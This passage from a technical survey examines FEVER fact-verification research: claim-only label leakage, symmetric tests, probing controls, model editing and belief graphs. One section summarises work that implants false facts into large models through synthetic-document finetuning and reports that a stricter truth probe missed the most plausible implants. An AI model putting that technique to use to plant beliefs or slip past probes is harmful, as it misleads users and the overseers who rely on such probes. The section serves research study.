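A paired comparison of two models depends on the claims that only one of them gets right. With ten such claims, the split must be at least nine to one to be statistically significant on a standard test, and with twenty it must be at least fifteen to five. Usmanova and colleagues treat any gap under about 5 points as noise in the labels on AVeriTeC and the other datasets they tested.

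FEVER has thousands of claims for each label, so luck is a minor concern when comparing two models. But more claims won't correct a bias that favours one model. If the models were trained years apart, it's worth removing the claims whose truth may have changed since 2017 and checking that the models still rank in the same order.

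## When the wording of a claim gives away its label

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT to label FEVER's claims without showing it the evidence. It labeled 61.7% of the development claims correctly, where guessing would get 33.3%. NSMN, the leading system from the 2018 competition, also read evidence from Wikipedia and got 69.7%, only 8 points more than BERT got from the claims alone.

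Anyone who trains a probe on FEVER claims has the same problem, because hidden states also record a claim's wording.

### What a claim-only classifier can learn

This BERT model is a claim-only classifier, which means it trains on claims and their labels, then labels new claims from their text alone. It can succeed by using patterns in the wording, but it can also succeed by using facts, because BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia.

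To see how much the facts matter, Schuster and colleagues trained an older kind of sentence classifier, InferSent, in two versions. One started with GloVe vectors, which encode how words are used across a large body of text. The other started with random numbers in their place, so it had no information about any word except what FEVER's training claims provided. The GloVe version scored 57.3% and the random version 54.1%. Most of BERT's advantage over guessing is therefore available without any outside knowledge. (The random version could still learn something about the world from FEVER itself, for example that people in these claims often turn out to be American actors. "Wording" has to include that sort of thing.)

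*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) repeated the comparison with RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained successor to BERT.

| Labels | Claim only | Claim and evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SUPPORTED, REFUTED, NEI | 61.5% | 88.9% |
| SUPPORTED, REFUTED | 79.1% | 92.2% |

Evidence helps this model much more than the gap between BERT and NSMN would suggest. But the 79.1% makes closed-book results harder to interpret, because Gopher scored about the same, 78%, from memory. Gopher's score probably owes more to knowledge, since the 15 labeled claims in its prompt were too few to teach it much about how FEVER's annotators write. Readers couldn't tell this from the two scores alone.

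### Finding the giveaway phrases

Schuster and colleagues looked for the cause by counting two-word phrases. The obvious measure is the share of a phrase's appearances that fall in REFUTED claims, but this favors rare phrases. A phrase that occurs once, in a REFUTED claim, has a share of 100% and is useless to a classifier. They therefore ranked phrases by local mutual information (LMI), which also takes frequency into account. For a phrase *w* and a label *l*:

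LMI(*w*, *l*) = p(*w*, *l*) × log( p(*l* | *w*) / p(*l*) )

Here p(*w*, *l*) is the share of all phrase occurrences in the dataset that are occurrences of *w* in claims labeled *l*. p(*l* | *w*) is the share of *w*'s occurrences that are in claims labeled *l*, and p(*l*) is what that share would be if *w* were unrelated to the label.

The top phrase on the REFUTED list is "did not". Based on the published figures, about 1,270 of every million phrases in the training claims are "did not", and about 1,056 of those are in REFUTED claims, so p(*l* | *w*) is about 0.83. The share of training claims that are REFUTED, p(*l*), is about 0.205. The natural logarithm of 0.83/0.205 is 1.40, and 0.001056 × 1.40 gives an LMI of about 0.00148. A phrase that occurred five times per million, always in REFUTED claims, would score only 0.000008.

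| Phrase | REFUTED share, training | REFUTED share, development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| did not | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | 90% | 96% |
| refused to | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | 88% | 96% |
| only ever | 86% | 82% |
| unable to | 88% | 95% |
| All claims, for comparison | 20% | 33% |

The development shares are higher partly because REFUTED claims are more common in that set. Converting the shares to odds removes this effect. "Did not" multiplies the odds that a claim is REFUTED by about 19 in the training set and about 18 in the development set, so the association is almost as strong in claims written from different Wikipedia pages. The associations between names and labels don't carry over. For example, "Will Ferrell" and "Tim Rice" are among the phrases most closely tied to NEI in training, but neither occurs in the development set.

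Some phrases, such as "at least" and "person who", are associated with the SUPPORTED label, probably because they come from making a true claim more general. Schuster and colleagues describe the match between the training and development sets as weaker for these phrases, since 72% of training claims with "at least" are SUPPORTED but only 48% of such development claims are. Much of that drop comes from the different mix of labels in the two sets. The phrase roughly doubles the odds of SUPPORTED in both.

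### Why annotators leave these phrases

An encyclopedia mostly describes what happened, so claims taken straight from it are mostly positive. Phrases like "did not" tend to appear when an annotator rewrites a true claim to make it false. Hardly anyone has a reason to write a true negative claim, such as that an actor did not play ice hockey.

The table also suggests that some annotators got around the highlighting Thorne and colleagues had added for "not" by writing "failed to", "refused to", "yet to" or "unable to", which negate a sentence without the highlighted word. "Only ever" makes a claim easy to refute without negating it, since a single film is enough to refute the claim that someone only ever worked in television.

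The word "not" also remained a clue to the label. Schulte, Binau and Derczynski (2020), in *Maintaining Quality in FEVER Annotation*, drew ten random samples of the training set with equal numbers of each label. On average, 4% of claims contained "not", and 86% of those were REFUTED. "Only" was just as common, and 90% of the claims containing it were REFUTED. Schulte and colleagues still conclude that FEVER is "somewhat free" of superficial patterns, though they acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with the claim-only results.

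A balanced sample has 29,775 claims per label, or 89,325 in all. About 3,570 contain "not", and about 3,070 of those are REFUTED. A classifier that answers REFUTED for claims containing "not" and SUPPORTED for the rest would get those 3,070 right, along with nearly all of the 29,775 SUPPORTED claims, for an accuracy of 36.5%. Adding "only" to the rule raises this to about 40%. Both words strongly predict REFUTED, but more than nine claims in ten contain neither, so the rule's accuracy is still far below 61.7%.

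Both papers can therefore be right, because no single word helps much in predicting labels across FEVER as a whole, but a classifier that combines thousands of weak clues does very well. Some of these clues are unexpected. Schulte and colleagues found that 53% of claims containing "to" are REFUTED and 49% of those containing "and" are SUPPORTED. Schuster and colleagues estimate that 34.3% of REFUTED development claims contain at least one of the 1,000 phrases most closely tied to that label. Deleting every claim that contains "not" would therefore leave most of the problem.

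Translating the claims doesn't remove this pattern either. *CsFEVER and CTKFacts* (2022) analyzed a Czech translation of FEVER and found that 91% of claims containing "není" ("is not") were REFUTED, again in balanced samples. For the same project, journalism students wrote new Czech claims from news reports, using FEVER's types of rewriting, and 79% of their claims containing "není" were REFUTED. The pattern seems to come from asking people to falsify sentences, whatever the language.

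### A test set in which the claim is no help

Schuster and colleagues then built a test on which the claim alone is worthless. They started from a FEVER claim with its evidence and wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that contradict the originals. Every claim then goes with both pieces of evidence. This is one of their examples:

| | "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons." | "He played for the Giants and no other team." |
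| --- | --- | --- |
| "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers." | REFUTED (the original pair) | SUPPORTED |
| "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers." | SUPPORTED | REFUTED |

Schuster and colleagues built a symmetric test set in which each claim appears once with each label, so "did not" no longer predicts the label. A classifier that looks only at the claim must give the same answer both times, so it is right exactly once. The same is true of a classifier that looks only at the evidence. The set has 956 claim-evidence pairs, made from 239 original pairs, and leaves out the NEI ("not enough info") label. Two people who relabeled 285 of the pairs agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time.

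The three systems tested all read the claim and the evidence. ESIM is an older network for comparing two sentences, and NSMN is a variant of it.

| System | SUPPORTED and REFUTED development claims | Symmetric test | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% | 23.1 points |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% | 24.9 points |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% | 27.9 points |

Scores below 60% may be better than their closeness to 50% suggests. The published scores are for the newly created pairs. If that excludes the 239 originals, a classifier that relies on wording should score below 50%. Suppose it labels the original Lakers claim correctly because of "did not". It then gets that claim wrong with the Giants evidence and gets one of the two remaining pairs right, so it scores one in three. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports 43.1% on the symmetric test for a small, deliberately weak model,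 which fits this reading, although a model that sometimes answers NEI could also fall below 50%. If this reading is right, the three systems used the evidence, but the claim's wording often outweighed it.

Prior knowledge could also explain part of the fall. A system that has learned about Magic Johnson has to disregard what it learned to accept that he played only for the Giants. This is probably a minor factor in these results, because ESIM, which started from GloVe vectors and had far less knowledge to disregard than BERT, fell by almost as much.

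Several methods recover some of the loss. Schuster and colleagues gave extra weight to training claims that contain a giveaway phrase but don't have the label it usually signals, until only about 35% of the weighted "did not" claims were REFUTED. BERT's score on the symmetric test rose to 61.6%, while its ordinary score fell to 84.6%. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) trained BERT alongside a claim-only model and combined their predictions during training, so that BERT gained little from learning to predict labels from the claim alone. This raised BERT's symmetric test score by 9.8 points, to about 66%. All of these are small models from 2019 and 2020, and little can be inferred from their scores about how a current model would do.

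The symmetric test also imitates how real sources change over time. Schuster and colleagues mention the claim "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true until the tennis player Simona Halep won in July 2019. A fact-checker should change its answer when its source changes. Bekoulis and colleagues describe a later dataset, VitaminC, which addresses this problem with pairs of similarly worded evidence, one supporting a claim and the other contradicting it. They advise against testing a practical fact-checker on FEVER alone.

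However, the symmetric set is unsuitable for research on stored knowledge. Half of its labels depend on invented evidence, so a model that sees only the claims scores 50%, no matter how much it knows about their subjects.

### Holding the claim fixed and swapping the evidence

*Decodable but Not Faithful* applies the idea of swapped evidence to hidden states. Both of its models, GPT-2 and the network trained from scratch, receive a piece of evidence, then a claim, then a marker, and predict the label. A linear classifier also predicts the label, using the average of the hidden states over part of this text. Unlike a standard probe's errors, the classifier's errors also adjust the language model during training. Its scores therefore reflect what training can put into the states, which may differ from what a model already held there.

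After training, *Decodable but Not Faithful* keeps the claim, replaces the evidence with a passage from another example, and checks whether the classifier's answer matches the new label or the original one.

| Model and averaged states | Accuracy | Matches new label after swap | Matches original label after swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, evidence | 44.1% | 45.8% | 23.4% |
| GPT-2, claim | 83.7% | 33.8% | 46.0% |
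| GPT-2, whole text | 83.6% | 34.4% | 44.6% |
| From scratch, evidence | 44.0% | 42.2% | 31.0% |
| From scratch, claim | 98.4% | not reported | not reported |
| From scratch, whole text | 99.0% | 98.2% | 1.4% |

According to the paper, the evidence classifiers are less accurate but do respond to evidence, while the others reach high accuracy by exploiting the claim's wording. The order of the text makes both parts of this interpretation doubtful.

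Because GPT-2 reads from left to right and the evidence comes first, a classifier that sees only the evidence states has no information about the claim it is labeling. After a swap, it can only follow the evidence, and it does so about as often (45.8%) as it is right on ordinary examples (44.1%). This result can't show that the model compares the evidence with the claim.

Even the 44% may be unremarkable. As a control, *Decodable but Not Faithful* trained the GPT-2 classifier on random labels, and it scored about 23%, which the paper describes as near chance. But random answers on three equally common labels would score 33%, so the test examples were probably unbalanced. If they had the same mix of labels as FEVER's training set, always answering SUPPORTED would have scored 55%.

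States over the claim come after the evidence and can carry information from it, so a classifier that reads them isn't claim-only in Schuster and colleagues' sense. GPT-2's claim states gave 83.7% accuracy, far above the 61.7% and 61.5% that BERT and RoBERTa reached from the claim's text. Swapping the evidence tests its influence more directly. If wording alone decided the answer, the classifier would still match the original label about 84% of the time after the swap, but it matched only 46% of the time. Information from the evidence must be reaching the claim states and changing a large share of the answers.

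The answers may have matched the new label only a third of the time because the new label wasn't the right answer. If the replacement passage is about another subject, it neither supports nor refutes the claim, whatever label it had in its own example. The answers probably also depended partly on the claim's wording, and this experiment can't separate the two effects.

A wording shortcut fits the network trained from scratch even less well. The paper reports a swap score of .960 for the classifier that reads this network's claim states, but in this looser swap the claim can change along with the evidence. A classifier that relied entirely on wording would do well by reading the new claim, and so would one that properly compared the new claim with the new evidence, so the score can't distinguish between them.

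Changing the evidence while keeping the claim fixed would show whether this classifier uses the evidence or only the claim's wording. The paper calls this test inapplicable because the classifier doesn't average over evidence tokens. That isn't a good reason, since claim states can carry information from the evidence, and the paper reports the test for the matching GPT-2 classifier. The classifier that reads the whole text can't be relying on the claim's wording alone, because with the claim unchanged, it moved to the new label 98.2% of the time and kept the original 1.4% of the time.

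It is unclear what the network did learn. It has only 16 million parameters, yet its 99% accuracy is well above RoBERTa's 88.9% with evidence, and above the roughly 80% of claims on which two annotators agree. Something about how the examples were put together probably made the task easier than FEVER. Copies of the same claim in training and test data could raise the ordinary accuracy, but a memorized label wouldn't change with the evidence. The passages chosen as stand-in evidence for NEI claims could also have made the task easier.

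Putting the claim before the evidence would make the experiment easier to interpret. The model's states at the claim tokens then can't contain any evidence, so they provide a claim-only baseline, while its states at the evidence tokens can reflect both texts. If the evidence states predict the label much better than the claim states do, the model has taken information from the evidence.

### Better evidence or better answers

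The FEVER score can also rise when the system's labels haven't improved, because it depends on the evidence as well as the label. If a new search method finds the missing sentence about Los Angeles County for the Rodney King claim, the system earns a point for a label it was already predicting correctly.

Chen and Li (2026), in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, measured how much of an improvement comes from the models' answers and how much from the evidence. They gave two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, 2,000 FEVER development claims with evidence ranked either by BM25, a standard keyword method, or by BGE, a neural network that reorders the same candidates. They then scored the answers from each condition with the evidence from both.

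| Model, and evidence it saw when answering | Scored with BM25's evidence | Scored with BGE's evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, BM25 | 43.4 | 45.9 |
| Qwen, BGE | 44.4 | 47.6 |
| Llama, BM25 | 36.7 | 38.8 |
| Llama, BGE | 36.0 | 38.6 |

Switching from BM25 to BGE raised Qwen's score by 4.20 points, from 43.4 to 47.6. Replacing only the evidence handed to the scorer raises the score by 2.45 points, and then switching to the new answers adds 1.75. If the answers are changed first, they add 0.94 points and the evidence adds 3.26. The split depends on the order because a claim scores only when both its answer and its evidence are right, but the evidence accounts for more than half of the gain in either order.

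For Llama, the evidence accounts for the whole rise in score. The score rose by 1.92 points, while the evidence alone added 2.08 or 2.59, so the new answers slightly lowered the score. Llama's plain accuracy rose by about a point, but the extra correct answers evidently weren't on claims for which the system also had complete evidence.

Average accuracy can hide large changes on a small group of claims. When Chen and Li let the models see up to 2,048 tokens of evidence instead of 256, Qwen's overall accuracy with BM25's evidence fell slightly, from 57.4% to 56.8%. But on the 109 claims where BGE supplied complete evidence that BM25 lacked, it rose from 38.7% to 59.5%. As a result, the gain from replacing the evidence grew by 1.17 points, whereas a calculation from the average rates would have predicted 0.11. To detect such changes, researchers need to save the answer and the evidence for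 each claim, and the probe score if they use probes.

Chen and Li also ran controls on 64 of the claims. With the evidence removed, Qwen answered NEI every time and scored 39.1%, the share of NEI claims in the sample. This was reasonable, because the prompt asked for answers based on evidence. But it means that deleting the evidence doesn't measure how much a claim's wording gives away about its label. Measuring that requires a classifier trained on the labels.

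Qwen kept its original answer 53.9% of the time when given evidence from another claim, and 82.1% of the time when given the original evidence in a different order. Reordering alone therefore changed about 18% of answers, and a study that swapped evidence without testing the effect of order would count such changes as sensitivity to the facts.

### Controls for a probing study

The easiest control is to shuffle the labels among the training claims, train the same probe, and test it on held-out claims with their real labels. Balanced accuracy should drop to chance. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the test. The 23% in *Decodable but Not Faithful* is an example of why researchers need to know the mix of labels before deciding that a score is at chance.

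Shuffling the labels also fails to detect a probe that relies only on giveaway phrases. It breaks the link between "did not" and REFUTED along with every other link, so such a probe easily passes this control.

Detecting a probe that relies on wording requires a text-only baseline, which is a classifier trained on the words of the same training claims and tested on the same held-out claims. One baseline should have no world knowledge, such as a simple word counter or InferSent with random vectors. A second, such as a claim-only BERT, should add some general knowledge. If a probe beats the word counter, it is using more than vocabulary, though the extra signal might still be grammar or topic. If it only matches the word counter, its accuracy is not evidence that the model represents truth, even at 80%.

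Comparing published scores is a poor substitute for running a claim-only baseline on the same data. Aiersilan's linear probe reached 85.8% accuracy on FEVER, against 79.1% for a two-label RoBERTa classifier that saw only the claims. But the probe trained on about 320 claims and RoBERTa on many thousands, which favors RoBERTa. The probe was also tested on only about 80 claims, so its score has a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way. Only a text classifier trained on the same 320 claims could show how much of the probe's accuracy comes from wording.

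FEVER also has claims whose wording suggests the wrong label. In a balanced sample, about 500 claims contain "not" but aren't labeled REFUTED. If a probe rates the SUPPORTED ones as false, it is probably responding to the word "not". Results on these claims are worth reporting separately because there are too few of them to affect the overall score much.

When the prompt includes evidence, the best way to check whether the model uses it is to replace it with evidence that changes the label. The new evidence should be written for the claim, as in the symmetric set, so that the new label is correct. The claim should come before the evidence. Running the prompt again with the same evidence in a different order shows how many answers change because of the order alone.

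A closed-book probe is given no evidence that could be swapped, so the claim itself has to state a different fact in the same phrasing. For example, "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" is false, and "Magic Johnson did not play for the Celtics" is true. A probe that relies on "did not" will give both about the same score. With enough such pairs, both affirmative and negated, no phrase predicts the label, and every label still matches the real-world facts, unlike in the symmetric set.

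## Changing a model's answer to one FEVER claim and watching the others

A researcher can also study how a model represents a claim by changing the model's answer to it and checking which other answers change. Suppose a model accepts the false FEVER claim "The Lion belongs to the genus Vulpes" (Vulpes is the genus of foxes). The researcher adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, until the model rejects the claim. If the model's answers draw on connected information about lions, it should now also reject paraphrases of the claim, and it should still accept the unrelated claim that Chile is a country.

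In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), Hase, Kozareva and colleagues ran this experiment on FEVER and three other datasets. Their models were very small by current standards, so the results are mostly of historical interest. Researchers still disagree about when an edited answer counts as a changed belief.

Hase and colleagues use "belief" in a modest sense, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that it makes sense to speak of a raccoon's beliefs because doing so helps predict what the raccoon will do. They expect a system with beliefs to respond to new information and show some logical consistency, both of which come in degrees.

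### How an edit works

Hase and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights, to judge whether FEVER claims were true. They used 115,409 claims, treating those labelled SUPPORTED as true and those labelled REFUTED as false. They used 94,469 for training, 10,496 for choosing settings and 10,444 for testing. The model saw no evidence, and it judged 78.3% of the test claims correctly.

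A straightforward way to edit such a model is to train it a little more on a single claim. The researcher computes the gradient, which measures how fast the model's error grows as each weight increases. Moving the weights a small step against the gradient makes the desired answer more likely. Hase and colleagues did this for up to 100 steps with AdamW, a standard training algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight.

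De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, instead trained a second neural network to make the edits. Their KnowledgeEditor takes the claim *x*, the model's current answer *ŷ* and the desired answer *y\**, and computes new weights *θ\** from the old weights *θ*:

*θ\** = *θ* + *g*(*x*, *ŷ*, *y\**, *θ*)

Within *g*, the change to each weight matrix is *s* × (*A* ⊙ *G* + *B*). *G* is the gradient for that matrix, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The editor produces the other three parts. *A* rescales the gradient, *B* adds a further correction, and *s* is a number between 0 and 1 that can switch the change off. A matrix of 768 by 768 weights has 589,824 entries, too many to predict one by one, so the editor builds *A* and *B* from two vectors of 768 numbers each.

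De Cao and colleagues trained the editor to make the new answer likely while keeping the model's probabilities for other claims within a small margin of their old values. When they instead limited how far the weights could move, edits still succeeded 99.1% of the time, but only 45.1% of the other answers stayed the same. Accuracy fell from 77.1% to about 50%, no better than giving every claim the same answer. Evidently, even a small change in the weights can badly disrupt the model's behavior.

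Hase and colleagues modified the training of this editor and called their version SLAG, for "sequential, local and generalizing". It can apply the update several times in a loop, and one variant practices making ten different edits in a row. They scored each method on FEVER in three ways:

- **Success rate:** the share of edited claims that get the desired answer.
- **Retain rate:** the share of other claims whose answers stay the same, whether right or wrong.
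- **Change in accuracy:** the difference in the model's accuracy on other claims.

These scores come from changing the model's answers only to claims it had got wrong. Earlier studies had mostly changed answers whether or not they were right, which is less useful and, on one of the other datasets, was also easier.

### One edit, then ten

| Method | Edits | Success rate | Retain rate | Change in accuracy (points) |
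| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdamW | 1 | 100% | 98.80% | +0.22 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 1 | 99.98% | 98.28% | −0.24 |
| SLAG, trained on single edits | 1 | 99.99% | 98.41% | −0.20 |
| AdamW | 10 | 92.81% | 91.86% | +1.16 |
| SLAG, trained on single edits | 10 | 74.13% | 39.86% | −27.13 |
| SLAG, trained on ten edits in a row | 10 | 91.27% | 70.30% | −11.96 |

With a retain rate of 98.80%, one edit changes about 125 other answers in a test set of this size. If ten AdamW edits each changed a separate random 1.2% of answers, about 89% would remain unchanged. The actual figure is slightly higher, perhaps because the edits keep changing the same fragile answers.

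The editor trained on single edits does far worse than expected from this kind of accumulation. Its three scores after ten edits suggest that the model ended up calling almost every claim false. On a half-true test set, that would give an accuracy of 50%, close to the roughly 51% that remains after the reported drop. An edit would then "succeed" whenever the original mistake was to call a false claim true. If 74% of the mistakes were of this kind, the original model must have called about 40% of the test claims false. Only those answers would stay the same, which matches the reported retain rate of 39.86%.

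The imbalance in the mistakes probably comes from the training set, where 73% of the claims were true, compared with 50% in the test set. As a result, the model answered "true" too often on the test claims. Correcting its mistakes mostly pushes it towards "false", which would also explain why AdamW's edits slightly improved accuracy on the other test claims. Hase and colleagues also suggest that the different mix of labels may account for this gain. On the development claims, which were 73% true like the training claims, a single AdamW edit lowered accuracy by 0.18 points.

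Learned editors also struggled with repeated edits, because they learn to modify one particular set of weights, which the first edit changes. Training on ten edits in a row helped, but they still did worse than AdamW on FEVER. MEND, a learned editor introduced in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) and tested on De Cao and colleagues' FEVER data, has the same weakness. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found MEND "completely unusable" for edits made one after another.

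### The belief graph

Hase and colleagues then reversed the model's answer, right or wrong, to each of the 10,444 test claims and recorded which other answers changed. They called the result a belief graph. Each claim is a point, and an arrow runs from one claim to another if reversing the first answer changed the second.

The graph has 1.88 million of about 109 million possible arrows, so the average edit changed 180 other answers. Every claim had at least one arrow. 5% of the claims changed in response to more than 1,088 different edits, and 5% of the edits changed more than 390 other answers.

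Hase and colleagues looked at parts of the graph, saw no reason why some claims were connected and others weren't, and described the links as "essentially random". They printed one section chosen to be representative and three random sets of 20 claims. A random set of 20 should contain only six or seven arrows, so a weak pattern would be easy to miss. A much better test would be to count how often arrows join claims that are about the same subject or share a phrase.

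It is also hard to say what a sensible graph would look like. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) later pointed out in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that denying a true statement usually leaves many possibilities open. If a model comes to reject "India borders 6 countries", the number might be five or seven, and the edit doesn't determine which border to remove or add. The belief graph includes thousands of edits like this, and nobody could list the answers that should change after each one.

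### Three claims in a chain

Hase and colleagues also looked at chains of arrows, in which reversing claim A changes claim B and reversing B changes claim C. In 66.64% of these chains on FEVER, reversing A also changed C. They call this share "update-transitivity".

In one of their examples, A is about which album the song "Hot Right Now" is on, B is about when the singer Bessie Smith died, and C is about who wrote *Despicable Me 2*. Reversing A changed B, reversing B changed C, and reversing A changed C. The chain counts as consistent, although the three facts are unrelated.

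If arrows were placed at random, only about 1.7% of chains would be completed in this way, because that is the share of possible arrows that exist. The graph therefore has a strong structure, even though its links make no sense as facts. A general push towards "true" or "false" could produce this structure. The following scores are invented, and the model answers "true" above 0.50:

| Claim | Before editing | After reversing A | After reversing B |
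| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: "Hot Right Now" | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| B: Bessie Smith | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| C: *Despicable Me 2* | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

Reversing A lowers the other two scores by 0.05, and reversing B lowers them by 0.02. Since B and C were barely above the cutoff, all three arrows appear. If reversing A had lowered C's score by only 0.005, C would have stayed "true" and the chain would have failed. De Cao and colleagues' results support this explanation, because the answers their edits changed by accident were mostly ones the model was already uncertain about.

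Even a perfectly rational system should sometimes score below 100%. Suppose someone believes that the sprinkler is off, the grass is dry and it hasn't rained. Learning that the sprinkler is on should make them believe the grass is wet. Learning only that the grass is wet might make them believe it has rained. But learning that the sprinkler is on shouldn't make them believe it has rained. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that another belief can break a chain of inferences in this way, and they expect 100% only where no such belief is involved.

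### Whether the answers were beliefs

The edited model is a claim-only classifier about as accurate as the earlier claim-only RoBERTa, so it may rely partly on wording that gives away the label.

Suppose the model rejects "Magic Johnson did not play for the Celtics" because of the words "did not". Training it to accept the sentence might teach it something about Johnson or just weaken its response to "did not". In the second case, its answers about unrelated people could change, and the resulting arrows would look random to anyone searching for links between facts.

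Hase and colleagues tested consistency directly, which avoids some of these problems, but they used other datasets because their FEVER data had no paraphrases or claims known to follow from one another. On zsRE, a set of questions about people and things, a model gave the same answer to two wordings of a question 69.5% of the time. Agreement was 92% when its original answer was right and 61% when it was wrong. On Wikidata5m, a set of facts to complete, agreement was 26%.

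LeapOfThought, the fourth dataset, pairs facts with their consequences, such as "a viper is a vertebrate" and "a viper has a brain". When the model accepted the fact, it judged the consequence correctly 85.6% of the time. When it got the consequence wrong, it should also have rejected the fact to be consistent, but it did so only 16.5% of the time. Hase and colleagues suggest that the model was too prone to answer "true" on this dataset. They conclude that models of this size have belief-like qualities "to only a limited extent". That seems fair for the other datasets, but the FEVER results alone can't support even this limited conclusion, because they don't include a test of whether related answers change together.

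### Finding related claims in FEVER

De Cao and colleagues paraphrased FEVER claims by machine-translating them into German and back. They kept only paraphrases to which the unedited BERT model gave the same answer as to the original claim. They then edited the model to change its answer to the original claim and checked whether its answers to the paraphrases changed too.

| Method | Other answers retained | Paraphrases that got the new answer |
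| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training, first layer only | 99.4% | 42.2% |
| Ordinary training, all layers | 87.0% | 95.6% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 98.1% | 82.7% |
| KnowledgeEditor, trained with paraphrases | 98.6% | 95.3% |

All four methods changed the answer to the edited claim at least 98% of the time. Training only the first layer usually left the paraphrases behind, so the model had changed its answer to a sentence without changing how it treated the fact. Training all layers reached the paraphrases but disturbed 13% of the other answers. (Hase and colleagues' AdamW edits also adjusted all layers, but with a learning rate a tenth as large, and disturbed about 1%. Some of the learned editor's advantage may therefore come from a poorly tuned alternative.)

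The paraphrase scores are probably too high. A sentence translated into German and back often keeps its names and much of its phrasing, so an edit that changes the model's response to certain words can carry over to the paraphrase without changing anything that could reasonably be called a belief.

The annotators' own mutations would make better tests, but the standard release doesn't record which type of mutation produced each claim. The copy on Hugging Face has only an identifier, the label, the claim and four fields that locate the evidence. The later release by Thorne and Vlachos restores some of the missing information by pairing claims with the original facts, but their paper doesn't describe labels for mutation types.

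Those pairs, which include 24,455 REFUTED claims, would still allow a useful experiment. A researcher could pick claims that a model wrongly accepts, edit the model to reject them, and check whether it accepts the original facts. Someone would have to read the pairs first, because some original facts don't directly contradict the altered claim, and the wording might also give away which sentence is original.

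Some claims are too ambiguous for any such test. Hase and colleagues mention "L.A. Guns is a tattoo shop", which could be about the shop or the metal band of that name. Until someone decides which one it means, it is unclear how editing this claim should affect the model's other answers.

### Do edited facts behave like beliefs in larger models?

Recent studies mostly edit specific facts, such as where a building is, and test the consequences in more varied ways. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) joined each edited prompt and its new answer into a statement and asked the edited model to check it. The models did much worse on these checks than you would expect from their editing scores. A model can therefore complete "The Space Needle is in" with "London" and still reject the statement that the Space Needle is in London, which seriously undermines the idea that the edit changed a belief.

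Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ran a more thorough test on Llama 3.3 70B, a model more than 500 times the size of Hase and colleagues' RoBERTa. They tried to implant 24 false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then checked whether the model used the false fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether it kept to the false fact when challenged. They compared three methods:

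- **Prompting**, which puts the false fact in the model's instructions, affected related tasks, but the model often abandoned the fact under pressure.
- **AlphaEdit**, a descendant of the weight-editing methods of 2021, did poorly at both.
- **Synthetic document finetuning**, which trains the model on 40,000 invented articles and other texts consistent with the fact, plus 40,000 ordinary web pages, usually succeeded at both.

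Slocum and colleagues told models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer according to common sense. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept the implanted fact. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, giving the model more time to reason made little difference.

The method worked less well for facts that contradict basic science. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Whether the model counts as believing the law therefore depends on the test used.

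Slocum and colleagues also applied a standard truth probe to the models' hidden states. It classified most facts implanted by prompting as true, although the prompted models often dropped them when challenged, so this result alone doesn't show that a model holds a stable belief. A stricter probe, trained to tell implanted falsehoods from truths, detected most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones implanted through documents.

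These results are good evidence that training can change a connected set of answers, at least when it includes thousands of varied texts about the fact and its consequences. They don't support the single-claim edits of 2021, which gave the model only one sentence and a label. Hase and colleagues add in their 2024 critique that a language model learns from many authors and may imitate different ones in different contexts. An edit could then change what the model says when it imitates one author but not others, and it would be unclear whose belief had changed.

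Researchers still use FEVER to evaluate editing methods, but mainly to test whether a method can make many edits without damaging the model. According to *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023), a learned editor called MALMEN can make thousands of edits at once, and its evaluation included closed-book FEVER. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) and *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) both use FEVER to study long series of edits. Slocum and colleagues, who test directly for belief, don't use FEVER in those tests.

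FEVER's two labels are a drawback even for testing whether edits succeed. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* describes editing sets in which half the desired answers are "true" and half "false". A model so damaged by editing that it answers "false" to everything would still pass half of those edits. It couldn't pass by repeating one answer if the questions asked for specific cities or people.

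## Translating hidden states into facts as a model judges a claim

Editing a model shows how its answers depend on each other, but not which facts it retrieves when it processes a claim. In *Unveiling LLMs*, Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2024) tried to identify these facts by having a model translate its own hidden states into words. They used Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer chat model from 2023, and took most of their claims from FEVER.

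The method produces a list of facts for each layer, which is much easier to read than thousands of numbers. But it's hard to tell whether the hidden states contained those facts or the translation added them.

### Two runs of the same model

In the first run, the researchers prompt Llama to act as a fact-checking journalist. Llama judges the claim true or false and lists facts in a simple logical notation. For "Edgar Allan Poe wrote Hamlet", the facts could be AuthorOf(Hamlet, William Shakespeare) and ¬AuthorOf(Hamlet, Edgar Allan Poe), where ¬ means "not". The researchers save the hidden states of the claim's tokens.

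The second run uses a different prompt with three solved examples, about Berlin, Hamlet and the Beatles, followed by the letter "x" in place of a fourth claim. The researchers replace the vector for "x" with one built from the saved hidden states, and Llama writes a verdict and facts as if "x" were a claim.

Since a claim has many tokens and "x" is a single slot, the researchers add hidden states together:

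*h̄*ˡ = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *h*ᵢˡ

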